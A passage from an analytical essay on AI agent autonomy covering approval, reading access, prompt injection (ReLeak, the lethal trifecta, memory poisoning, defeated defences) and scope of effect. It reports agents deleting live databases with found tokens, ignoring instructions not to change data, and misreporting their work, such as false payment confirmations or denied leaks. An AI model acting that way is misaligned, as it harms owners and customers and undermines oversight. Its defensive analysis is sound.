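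Checking an agent's work afterwards is not reliably better. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made errors the supplied tests didn't catch. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, yet they fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error, compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time may have gone into fixing it.

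A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that a run of good work makes people less careful.

Better displays may not solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

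### When another agent approves

If people are this unreliable, a company might have a second AI system approve the first one's actions. The definition of approval allows this if the approver is separate from the agent and can refuse its actions, and if the harness enforces those refusals.

Anthropic's automated approver for Claude Code missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the approver is arguably a step back for someone who approves every action carefully, though the surveys suggest that many people don't. Volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues missed between 24% and 55%, but the two tests used different actions, so we can't conclude that the automated approver is better.

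An automated approver can also work as intended and still leave the decision to a tired person. In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven extra actions to the user, and people approved nearly half of them.

Agents that approve each other's work inside one system are a harder case. Suppose the agent in set-up A hands its forty supplier emails to forty subagents and checks each reply before it goes out. Each subagent has an approver that could refuse, so each one, considered alone, has low action autonomy. But the owner gets no request for approval, and nobody outside the group can stop a reply. For her and her suppliers, the group works as a single agent with the same high action autonomy as before. If the subagents and the agent checking them run on the same model, they may also misread her instructions in the same way.

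## Why starting and approving are separate questions

An agent that starts by itself doesn't necessarily act by itself, though writers often treat the two as the same. Cheong, Hua and colleagues count the ability to "trigger itself" as one of three axes of higher autonomy in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. Their example is an agent that drafts a reply and proposes a call when an important email arrives. That agent starts without its user, but a draft and a proposal don't commit the user to anything.

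### Four combinations

Real systems exist for every combination of who starts the work and whether anyone approves the actions.

| | Someone approves each action | Nobody approves each action |
|---|---|---|
| **A person starts it** | Claude Code with its default settings | Claude Code with full automatic approval |
| **Something else starts it** | Chase's email assistant | Automatic emergency braking; the F-16's ground-collision system |

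Set-up A belongs with Claude Code on automatic approval, and set-up B belongs with Chase's assistant. On a single scale, default Claude Code could go at the bottom and emergency braking at the top, but the order of the two groups between them isn't obvious.

One program can also move between the rows. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft's email program. In its manual mode, LookOut did nothing until the user clicked an icon. In its automatic modes, it read each message the user opened and estimated whether the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking. In every mode, the user could correct the appointment before saving it.

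### Braking and pulling up without permission

Emergency braking and the F-16's system are useful examples because both start themselves, act without approval, and have long safety records. They are not AI agents, because neither contains a language model.

Automatic emergency braking detects a likely collision and applies the brakes. Some cars have only a forward collision warning, which alerts the driver but leaves the braking to them. Both systems start themselves, so comparing them gives some idea of the effect of requiring a person to respond. Aukema, Berman and colleagues, in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, matched police crash reports to equipment records for 47 million vehicles. Warnings alone reduced front-to-rear crashes by 16%, while warnings plus automatic braking reduced them by 49%.

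The study lacked reliable mileage data for each car, so it used crashes in which a car was hit from behind as a measure of exposure. If automatic braking causes some of those crashes by stopping cars suddenly, this method overstates the benefit. Cars with only a warning may also differ from the others in ways the statistical controls missed.

Still, a larger study found the same 49% reduction. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety regulator, covered 98 million vehicles. The reduction grew from 46% in the oldest models to 52% in the newest. The partnership couldn't tell whether a car's braking system was on at the time of a crash, which probably makes the estimate too low.

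Lane-keeping systems follow a similar pattern, though the effects are much smaller. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found that lane-departure warnings alone had no significant effect on crashes in which cars ran off the road. Adding automatic steering corrections reduced these crashes by about 5%. But acting without approval doesn't guarantee a large benefit. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced the relevant crashes by only 8.5%.

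A warning helps only if the driver notices it and responds in time. The same would be true of a car that asked permission to brake, although the driver would only have to agree rather than brake.

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the system takes over as soon as the path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

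Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who passed out during a turn of more than 8 g. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up when the pilot was less than four seconds from death. A request for approval would have been useless, because the pilot was unconscious and couldn't have answered it. Pilots can override the system, but that is interruption rather than approval in the terms used earlier, and this pilot couldn't have done that either.

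Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, and its count has no comparison group. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, offers some support, though it also helped develop the system. Ground collisions had historically caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and one of the laboratory's experts says Auto GCAS has "essentially solved" the problem on the models that first received it. In flight tests, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Treated as independent trials, these recoveries are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560.

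Both systems work within narrow limits. The US standard for emergency braking includes tests for false activation, according to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The purpose of Auto GCAS is to prevent collisions, but Airman Magazine lists this as the lowest priority of the system's three requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

These records are good evidence that a machine can safely start itself and act without approval when it has one or two possible actions and a measurable reason to take them. They are much weaker evidence about AI agents. The designers of Auto GCAS could test its one manoeuvre repeatedly, but an agent with permission to send email can write almost anything to anyone, so its designers can't test every action it might take.

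### Accountants, computer security and contract law

Accountants have long separated starting a transaction from approving it. Under separation of duties, the employee who requests a payment can't also authorize it. A second person may then catch the first person's mistake, and fraud usually requires two people to cooperate.

David Clark and David Wilson built this principle into a computer security model in 1987. In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change important data only by running approved programs, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. Whoever draws up that list has to divide the work among several people. For a purchase, one person might authorize the order, another record the delivery, a third record the invoice and a fourth authorize the payment. The model also prevents the person who certifies a program from running it.

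This separation is stricter than the one between initiation and action autonomy. Who starts an agent and who approves its actions are separate questions even when the same person does both, as is usually the case with Claude Code. An accountant would object to that arrangement if an employee could ask the company's agent to prepare a payment to herself and then approve it. In set-up B, a supplier starts the run and the owner approves the reply, so B does better by the accountant's standard.

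American contract law separates the two less cleanly. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* defines an "electronic agent" in a law passed in 2000. The definition covers a program that works by itself to "initiate an action or respond" to electronic records "in whole or in part" without any person's "review or action" at the time.

The definition covers programs that either initiate an action or respond, so a program that only responds can qualify. In both cases, no person can be involved at the time. The definition therefore makes human involvement matter more than whether the program moves first. But "review or action" is broader than approval. A person's request might count as action, in which case the definition would depend partly on who starts the process.

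Set-up A probably qualifies, because it answers suppliers without anyone reviewing the emails, although one could argue that the owner's request a few minutes earlier was an action "at the time". Set-up B seems not to qualify when it sends a reply, because the owner has just reviewed the reply. But the words "in whole or in part" make this less certain, since B reads and drafts without her.

### When to act, ask or wait

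Approval also affects how confident an agent should be before it starts something. Horvitz compares the expected value of acting, asking the user, and doing nothing. In a university lecture, Mutlu calls these options act, ask and wait.

Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants an action. Count waiting as zero, a wanted action as a benefit $B$, and an unwanted action as a cost $C$. Acting is then worth $pB - (1-p)C$ on average, which is better than waiting when

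$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

Suppose a useful email has a value of 1 and an unwanted one has a value of −4. An agent that can't ask its user should send the email only if it is more than 80% sure that the user wants it.

Now suppose the agent can ask the user, who approves only the actions she wants. If asking takes time and attention that she values at $k$, its expected value is $pB - k$. Asking is better than waiting when $p > k/B$, and acting without asking is better than asking when $p > 1 - k/C$. If $k$ is 0.1, asking is the best option for any probability between 0.1 and 0.975.

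Approval makes it worthwhile for an agent to start on things its user probably doesn't want. If an agent is 20% confident that its user wants an email sent, sending it unasked would have an expected value of −3, while drafting it and asking first would have an expected value of 0.1. An agent that starts work on its own more often may therefore need more approval, whereas a single scale of autonomy would suggest that it needs less.

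The advantage shrinks as the penalty for asking, $k$, grows. At $k = 0.5$, asking is best only between 0.5 and 0.875. Once $k$ reaches $BC/(B+C)$, or 0.8 in this example, asking is never best. Horvitz also points out that the penalties depend on what the user is doing. An unwanted action does more harm when she is concentrating on something else, so the agent should then be more certain before it acts.

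The assumption that the user approves only wanted actions is too generous. If she accepts a share $g$ of the wanted actions and $h$ of the unwanted ones, asking is worth

$$pgB - (1-p)hC - k.$$

Using the acceptance rates that Hossain and colleagues found for ordinary prompts, 0.92 for $g$ and 0.55 for $h$, gives a very different result.

| Situation, with $B = 1$ and $C = 4$ | Wait below | Ask between | Act above |
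|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't ask | 0.80 | Never | 0.80 |
| Perfect approver, $k = 0.1$ | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Perfect approver, $k = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Approver with the experiment's error rates, $k = 0.1$ | 0.74 | 0.74 and 0.90 | 0.90 |

With an approver this unreliable, the agent should be 74% confident before it asks, not far below the 80% it would need to act without an approver. The numbers are only illustrative, because the experiment used artificial tasks and the costs are invented. But they suggest that a designer can't decide how readily an agent should start without knowing how well people check its proposals.

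The same formula explains why Auto GCAS doesn't ask. An unconscious pilot can't accept anything, so $g$ and $h$ are both zero and asking is worth $-k$ at every level of confidence. The system's late trigger also makes sense in these terms. A pilot who is able to pull up will normally do so before the last moment, so if the pilot still hasn't, a recovery is more likely to be wanted. Waiting does almost no harm as long as the aircraft can still recover.

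### Do the two come apart in practice?

A standing instruction can both start an agent and approve its action, but the person who wrote it can change either part separately. Suppose the mailbox owner writes "whenever a supplier asks for our price list, send it". She is letting a supplier's request start the agent, and she is permitting the agent to send the list. If she replaced "send it" with "draft a reply", a supplier's request would still start the agent, but it could no longer send the list. She could also keep the permission to send and have the agent wait for her request.

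Starting and approving are harder to separate when a request is very specific. A user who types "send Ana the attached invoice" starts the run and leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. Asking her again before sending would add little, unless the agent might pick the wrong Ana. If she types "deal with this week's supplier mail", she starts the work without having seen any of the forty replies the agent will write. The less a request leaves for the agent to choose, the more it also works as approval.

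An approval can also be a trigger. If set-up B stops after saving a draft, the owner's click two weeks later may start a new run that sends it. We can still ask who could have prevented the run and who could have refused the email, although here the owner could have done both by not clicking.

Another objection is that whoever proposes the actions shapes what gets approved. Suppose a supplier complains about a late payment. The owner would most like to send a short apology, which is worth 10 to her. A reply offering a 5% late fee is worth 6, and sending nothing is worth 0. If the agent drafts only the offer and she can only say yes or no, she will approve it and end up 4 worse off than if she had sent the apology. She also can't approve a reply to a message that the agent ignored.

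This is a limit on approval, but it comes from who writes the proposals, not who starts the run. Default Claude Code has the same influence over its user, even though she starts every run. An agent that starts itself has some additional influence because it can also choose the subject and the timing. Letting the owner edit drafts or ask for alternatives, as Chase's assistant does, would reduce the problem without changing what starts the agent.

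The most serious objection is that frequent starts weaken approval. At the pace Hossain and colleagues measured, approving forty drafts takes the owner about 11 minutes a day. If her business grows and four hundred messages arrive each day, she needs nearly two hours. She will probably start skimming, turn on automatic approval or let the queue grow. Even if her agent's approval settings haven't changed, they now give her less control.

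There is little direct evidence on how quickly this happens. Some programmers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues had become less careful over time, but the survey didn't show that the number of requests was the cause. In Yan's experiment, people who had fewer decisions to make because a model handled some routine actions were no stricter about the rest. But the experiment covered only one simulated day, so it is weak evidence about the effects of months of interruptions.

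Starting and approving are independent by definition, because the answer to one never settles the other. A designer can also build all four combinations, except where nobody could respond in time to approve anything. In practice, though, starting affects approving, because each new start can add to the approver's work. Someone who connects an agent to a busier inbox should check whether its approvals still work, even if they haven't changed the approval settings.

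## What the agent may read

In both set-ups, the agent reads the whole mailbox without asking anyone. Set-up B requires approval for sending and deleting, but the owner probably never thought to include reading, because reading a message doesn't change it.

An agent's information gathering can be described by what it can reach, who chooses what it reads, and who wrote that material. Agents with the same "read-only access" can differ on all three. If a programmer pastes one file into a request and the agent has no other access, the programmer chooses everything the agent reads. In set-up A, the agent chooses what to read by searching the mailbox. In set-up B, a supplier chooses what the agent reads first in each run by sending it, and the agent chooses the rest. The owner wrote some of what is in the mailbox, but anyone who knows her address can add to it.

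### Is reading harmless?

Safin and Balta consider a read-only agent suitable for high autonomy even under strict rules, because it has little chance to take a consequential wrong action. This is convincing for their agent that monitors new legislation, because laws are public and an attacker can't easily plant text in them. It is much less convincing for an agent that reads a mailbox, because a mailbox is full of private information and strangers can send messages to it.

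Reading can cause harm by exposing private data, bringing in text written by an attacker, or letting the agent combine facts to learn something its owner never meant it to know.

A password that the agent reads early in a run can end up in an email it writes later. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts opening a sensitive file without authorization as overreach in itself. In one test, a user asks a coding agent to move an old database to a new format. The agent opens a file of live login details and copies them into the script it is writing, although a reference to them would have been enough.

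The agents overreached in about 20% of 10,000 runs. That figure includes unrequested file changes as well as reads. It isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the method steered runs towards the scenarios that caused the most trouble. The comparison between agents is more useful. The software around the model accounted for 56% of the variation in overreach rates, compared with 21% for the model itself.

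### Leaks without an attacker

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested how well agents handle sensitive data when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees, processing refunds and booking flights. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each of three unnamed models. Another model played the user and graded the runs against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task. People checked a sample of the grades and agreed with over 95% of them.

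Across both institutes, agents did everything correctly and handled all data safely in 189 of 703 scored runs, or about 27%. A run failed if the agent missed a single criterion. An agent that passes each of ten independent checks 90% of the time will pass all ten only 35% of the time. Agents met 80% to 100% of the individual safety criteria, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

Agents that completed their tasks correctly sometimes still mishandled data. In one task, a pushy customer with a late laptop order asked for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent wasn't allowed to share. In Singapore's runs, two models met every correctness criterion every time, but none of their runs was fully safe. The third model was slightly less accurate but leaked nothing. In a refund task, an agent noted that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags, revealed them to the customer,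 and then reported that it hadn't.

These results depend heavily on the tasks. The safest model handled data without fault in 119 of 120 runs of the tasks Singapore designed, but in only 60 of 106 scored runs of Korea's. The results also depend on the test environment. On Singapore's tasks, 58% of the same model's runs were fully correct and safe in one institute's environment, compared with 35% in the other's.

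Restricting what agents can access would prevent some of these leaks. An agent that can't look up supplier prices can't disclose them, even if a customer pressures it. But other tasks required the agent to read sensitive material and leave it out of what it wrote. In one, the agent had to summarize a meeting for an outside company from notes that discussed suing that company.

### Putting facts together

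In two of the Korean tasks, agents combined internal sources into public documents. They wrote a progress report from a code repository and a database, and help articles from customer support records. In both tasks, some agents published customer information that they should have anonymized.

An agent might also infer something that none of its sources states. These tasks didn't test that. Suppose the mailbox contains an appointment with a lawyer, a bank's valuation of the business and a question to the landlord about transferring the lease. No message mentions a sale, but an agent that reads all three could conclude that the owner is planning one and mention it in a draft to a supplier. Permissions are a poor defence against this because people grant access one source at a time, and no single source reveals the planned sale.

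### Prompt injection

Language models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but they also tend to follow instructions that their users never gave. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a model receives the owner's request and the contents of an email as one sequence of text. It can't reliably give the two different authority. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in something the agent will read. The strangers who gave tasks to the agents in *Agents of Chaos* had to ask them directly, but planted instructions can work even if the attacker never talks to the agent.

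Filters can catch some planted text, but Willison argues that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in security. If a filter independently stops each malicious message with probability 0.95, the chance that at least one of $n$ messages gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^n.$$

For 20 messages, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. The model might not act on that message, but a real attacker can also learn from failed attempts, which this calculation leaves out.

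Attackers who can adapt to a defence usually succeed in tests. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) discusses an October 2025 study in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks. Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop almost every attack. The researchers' automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and people in an online competition defeated all 12.

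### An email nobody opened

Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026), published by the security company Cato Networks on December 3, 2026, describes three ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email, chats and files. In each, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. The recipient doesn't have to open it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). When the recipient later makes an ordinary request to Copilot, Copilot retrieves the email and leaks data to the attacker.

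Microsoft fixed the flaws between September 17 and November 15, and Cato knows of no customers who were affected. A similar flaw in Copilot, EchoLeak, had become public in June 2025, again with no evidence of malicious use, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) reports that Cato's researchers concluded "too little progress has been made" since then. Cato sells protection against such attacks, but Microsoft's fixes support Cato's account of the flaws themselves.

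The case also shows that controlling who starts an agent doesn't control what it reads. The recipient started the run, as the owner does in set-up A, and the attacker's email still reached the model.

### Reads that are also acts

Some ways of reading information also send information out. When an agent opens a web page, the server receives the page's address, which can contain text the agent wrote. Willison points out that loading an image or giving the user a link to click can send data out in the same way.

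An agent can reveal information by reading, even when there is no attacker. If the owner is thinking of dropping her largest supplier, her agent might search that supplier's customer website for the notice period, and the supplier could see that her account had looked it up. Reading can also change the owner's own systems. If the mail program marks a message as read once the agent has opened it, the owner may never notice the message.

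A read is also an action if it lets anyone else learn something or changes anything that someone relies on. In those cases, the owner should decide whether it needs approval. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) similarly counts requests to arbitrary web addresses as external communication, even for an agent that is only doing research. In another of its examples, a travel assistant may open addresses from trusted sources but not ones it composed itself. This stops the assistant from writing private data into an address, although a website can still see which of its pages the assistant opens.

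### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison argues that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker's text reaches the model, which treats it as an instruction, collects private data, and sends the data out through one of the agent's tools.

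The argument assumes that the model will sometimes obey planted text. The tests of defences make this assumption hard to reject, and the model doesn't have to obey often, because an attacker can keep trying. The three conditions concern the agent's access and permissions, so an owner can check them without estimating how easily the model is fooled. But the argument shows only that theft is possible. Researchers found the Copilot flaws while looking for weaknesses, so we can infer little from them about how often criminals succeed.

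Meta's Rule of Two turns this argument into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule covers more than theft, because "changes state" includes deleting a file or making a payment. Set-up A has all three and no supervision, so it breaks the rule. Set-up B follows it only if the owner's approvals work and nothing can leave by a route that bypasses them.

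### Does removing one element suffice?

Completely removing any one element prevents this kind of theft. This is difficult to do in a mailbox, and other harms would still be possible.

| Element removed | How the owner could do it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Let the agent read mail only from known senders | A known sender forwards a stranger's text |
| Private data | Give the agent a separate, empty mailbox | Planted text makes the agent send spam |
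| Changes and communication | Approve every message and block other routes out | She approves a bad message or overlooks a route |

Willison first welcomed Meta's rule because it covers harms besides theft, but he later updated his post to object to treating the second row as safe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other protections and says it doesn't guard against an agent's own mistakes. The rule would not have prevented the leaks that Baek and colleagues found when no attacker was involved.

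The setup in the last row depends on the approver and on knowing every route by which data can leave. Hossain and colleagues found that people often approve bad requests, and Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly. Routes are also easy to misjudge. In the ReLeak case, AIAIAI.FYI notes that a documented block on outgoing traffic failed.

Memory is another problem, because the rule applies to one session at a time. *ASTELD* (2026) warns that planted text could get an OpenClaw agent to alter its memory files, so that the attack survives a restart. A later session might then start with the attacker's instructions in memory and have access to both private data and a way to send it. Splitting a job into sessions helps only if untrusted text doesn't carry over. Meta also allows an agent's permissions to change within a session. For example, the agent could research on the open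 web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

### Reading too little

An agent that reads too little can also cause harm by guessing what it could have looked up. In one of Baek and colleagues' tasks, agents had to email employees about a job handover. Some guessed an address instead of looking it up, and they used the wrong domain at least eight times. If somebody else owned that domain, the agent could have leaked the email's contents to them.

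In the flight-booking task, an agent clicked "Pay" but didn't check the page that followed. It still claimed to have seen a confirmation and added two flights to the user's calendar. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) has a category for unsupported claims like this, which also includes agents saying that something doesn't exist after they failed to retrieve it.

Wider access would not have prevented these errors, because the agents could already reach the information they needed. But narrow access can cause similar errors. If the owner in set-up B worries about leaks and lets her agent read only the newest message from each supplier, the agent may draft an acceptance when a supplier repeats an offer she rejected last week. It would do better if it could read all her correspondence with that supplier but not her letters from the bank. The supplier's messages could still contain planted text, but the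 agent would have less private information to give away.

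## How much the agent can change

The two email set-ups have the same scope of effect because the agent's permissions in both let it write to anyone and delete everything in the mailbox. The main difference once a run is under way is the owner's approval in set-up B. Approval makes a bad deletion less likely, but if the owner approves one by mistake, the agent can delete just as much.

Scope of effect is the most an agent can change, regardless of what it usually does. An agent that has deleted only newsletters for a year can still delete the whole mailbox if its permissions allow it.

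Four things determine how large a change can be:

- *Reach* is which systems and people the change can affect. The email agent works in one mailbox, but its messages can go to every supplier the owner has.
- *Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo the change, and at what cost. Safin and Balta point out that this depends on the action and not on who authorized it. The owner can discard a draft, but she can't unsend an email, even one she approved.
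- *Duration* is how long the change lasts. If the agent creates a rule that forwards invoices to an outside address, that one action keeps sending out invoices until someone finds the rule.
- *Number* is how many times the agent can repeat an action, and how many copies of it can do so at once.

### Told, permitted and able

An agent's instructions can differ from what its owner means to allow, and both can differ from what the agent is technically able to do. The owner in set-up A tells her agent to deal with this week's supplier mail, and she means to let it use the whole mailbox. If the agent runs on her office computer, it may also be able to open a password file she has forgotten about.

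Instructions affect how agents behave. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks in two versions, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code overreached in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. In another example, three of four agents asked to tidy a folder deleted the only copy of the login details for a live system. But a statement in the prompt, like Summer Yue's instruction to wait, doesn't reduce how much the agent can change.

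An agent's scope therefore depends on the permissions that systems enforce, including any that the owner granted by accident. But an agent can do more than these permissions allow by breaking into a system, as OpenAI's test agents did at Hugging Face.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing expanded the scope of its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) late in the design. MCAS pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Like the F-16's ground-collision system, MCAS started itself and acted without approval.

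MCAS originally worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified, Boeing's test pilots found that the plane handled poorly near stalls at lower speeds. Boeing then let MCAS start at those speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so raising the limit about fourfold increased MCAS's power by less than that.

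The new limit also applied to each command, not to the total. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, whatever its current position. If the sensor kept giving a false high reading, MCAS would act again five seconds after the pilot corrected the stabilizer and released the switch. It did this more than 20 times on the first flight that crashed. MCAS relied on one sensor, so a single fault could start the cycle. Boeing had fitted an earlier version to a military tanker, where it used at least two sensors and could act only once per activation.

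In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a false activation within four seconds, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of regulators. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it could move it about 1.1 degrees in that time. The original limit would have stopped the movement after about two seconds, whatever the pilot did. With the new limit, one command could continue for nine seconds, so safety depended much more on how quickly the pilot responded.

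Boeing had reason to doubt the four-second assumption. In 2012, before the redesign, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that regulators require specific safeguards against catastrophic failures. Boeing put the failure in a less severe category and didn't redo its safety assessments when it expanded MCAS.

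Reusing the tanker's design made the expansion easier to overlook. Bellamy (2019) reports that engineers started from a table of high-speed values for the tanker and added low-speed values during flight testing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing hadn't consistently updated its hazard and safety analyses to reflect the changes.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound minor. In 2013, employees planned to describe it externally as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. On the day Boeing approved the redesign, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure couldn't determine whether the pilot knew about it. Boeing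 says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times. Both accounts could be true, because the international review found that information about MCAS reached disconnected groups within the FAA, which made its implications hard to see.

Boeing's revised MCAS software compares two sensors and activates only once each time the nose rises too high. It also stops moving the stabilizer before pilots lose the ability to counter it. The FAA also required changes to pilot training and sensor maintenance, so it didn't treat MCAS's power over the stabilizer as the only problem.

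### Two deleted databases

In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

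Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete data. Railway's Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that Railway offered narrower tokens but didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he describes for scripts are limited to a workspace, project or environment, not to one kind of action. A token limited to staging would have protected the live database, but one for managing the live system's domains might still have been able to delete that system's data.

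The backups were on the same volume as the database, so they seemed to have been deleted too. Crane first restored a copy that was three months old. Railway, which keeps off-site copies for disasters, later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The recovery didn't undo all the harm, because on the morning after the deletion customers had arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

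Railway users who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the command the agent used took effect immediately, with no such window. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a Railway employee had told another customer, in *Postgress volume lost*, that deletions made this way were permanent. Railway then extended the 48-hour window to these commands, as its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced.

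That window doesn't cover data erased from inside a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for the same help as PocketOS after a database command wiped a business's records. docrocket-mad was told that Railway couldn't reverse the command because the storage volume was intact.

In 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company whose users build software by describing it, destroyed more than 1,200 records, according to Qu and colleagues' *Overeager Coding Agents*. The user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no changes. Replit let the agent work directly on the live database during development, so it didn't need to find an access token. The agent told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he managed to. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the company would automatically separate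 development databases from live ones.

### An agent that finds a key

Under the definition here, the PocketOS agent's scope included the token's powers even before it found the token, because it could already read the file and Railway would already have accepted the token. One could also argue that finding the token enlarged the agent's scope, since Crane would probably have described the agent as confined to staging.

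This means that a list of the permissions an agent starts with isn't enough. Call that list $P_0$, and let $g(P)$ be any further permissions that an agent with permissions $P$ could obtain by using them. Then

$$P_{n+1} = P_n \cup g(P_n),$$

and the agent's scope depends on the set this reaches when it stops growing. For PocketOS, $P_0$ included reading files on the developer's machine, $P_1$ added the token, and the token added control of the live database. An agent that can create new tokens, or change its own settings, has everything those could give it.

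Nobody can calculate exactly everything an agent could change, partly because it might persuade a person to give it more access. But an owner can search the files the agent can read for passwords and tokens, which the agent could also use to get more access. Read permissions therefore affect how much an agent can change, even when reading changes nothing by itself.

An agent can also combine several permissions to do more than any one of them was meant to allow, as Bucci, Caballero and Karp warn in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*. If the mailbox owner's agent can send email and she gives it a customer list so it can look up addresses, it can email every customer at once.

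### Ways to narrow scope, and their costs

Computer security has a long-standing rule, called least privilege, that a program should have only the access it needs for its job. Someone has to work out in advance what that access is, which is harder for an agent than for an ordinary program because the agent chooses its steps as it goes. If its permissions are too narrow, it stops halfway or keeps asking for more, and its owner may give up and grant it full access. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* argues that common login systems already favour convenience over least privilege, and that this is acceptable when a person is present but dangerous with agents.

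Permissions should also expire. Bucci and colleagues note that grants without an end date accumulate and outlast the reasons for them. Renewing permissions takes work, though, and an agent may stop if nobody is available to renew them.

Spending caps limit how much an agent can lose, even in ways nobody foresaw. Caps work only for things the system can count, such as money, messages or computing time. A low cap will sometimes interrupt good work, and a cap on each payment does little if the agent can make many payments.

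A test environment lets an agent make mistakes on a copy of the real system. Someone has to maintain the copy, and it may differ from the real system in important ways. Yue's test inbox, for example, was much smaller than her real one. The two systems also need separate credentials. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment, but the token it found wasn't limited to that environment.

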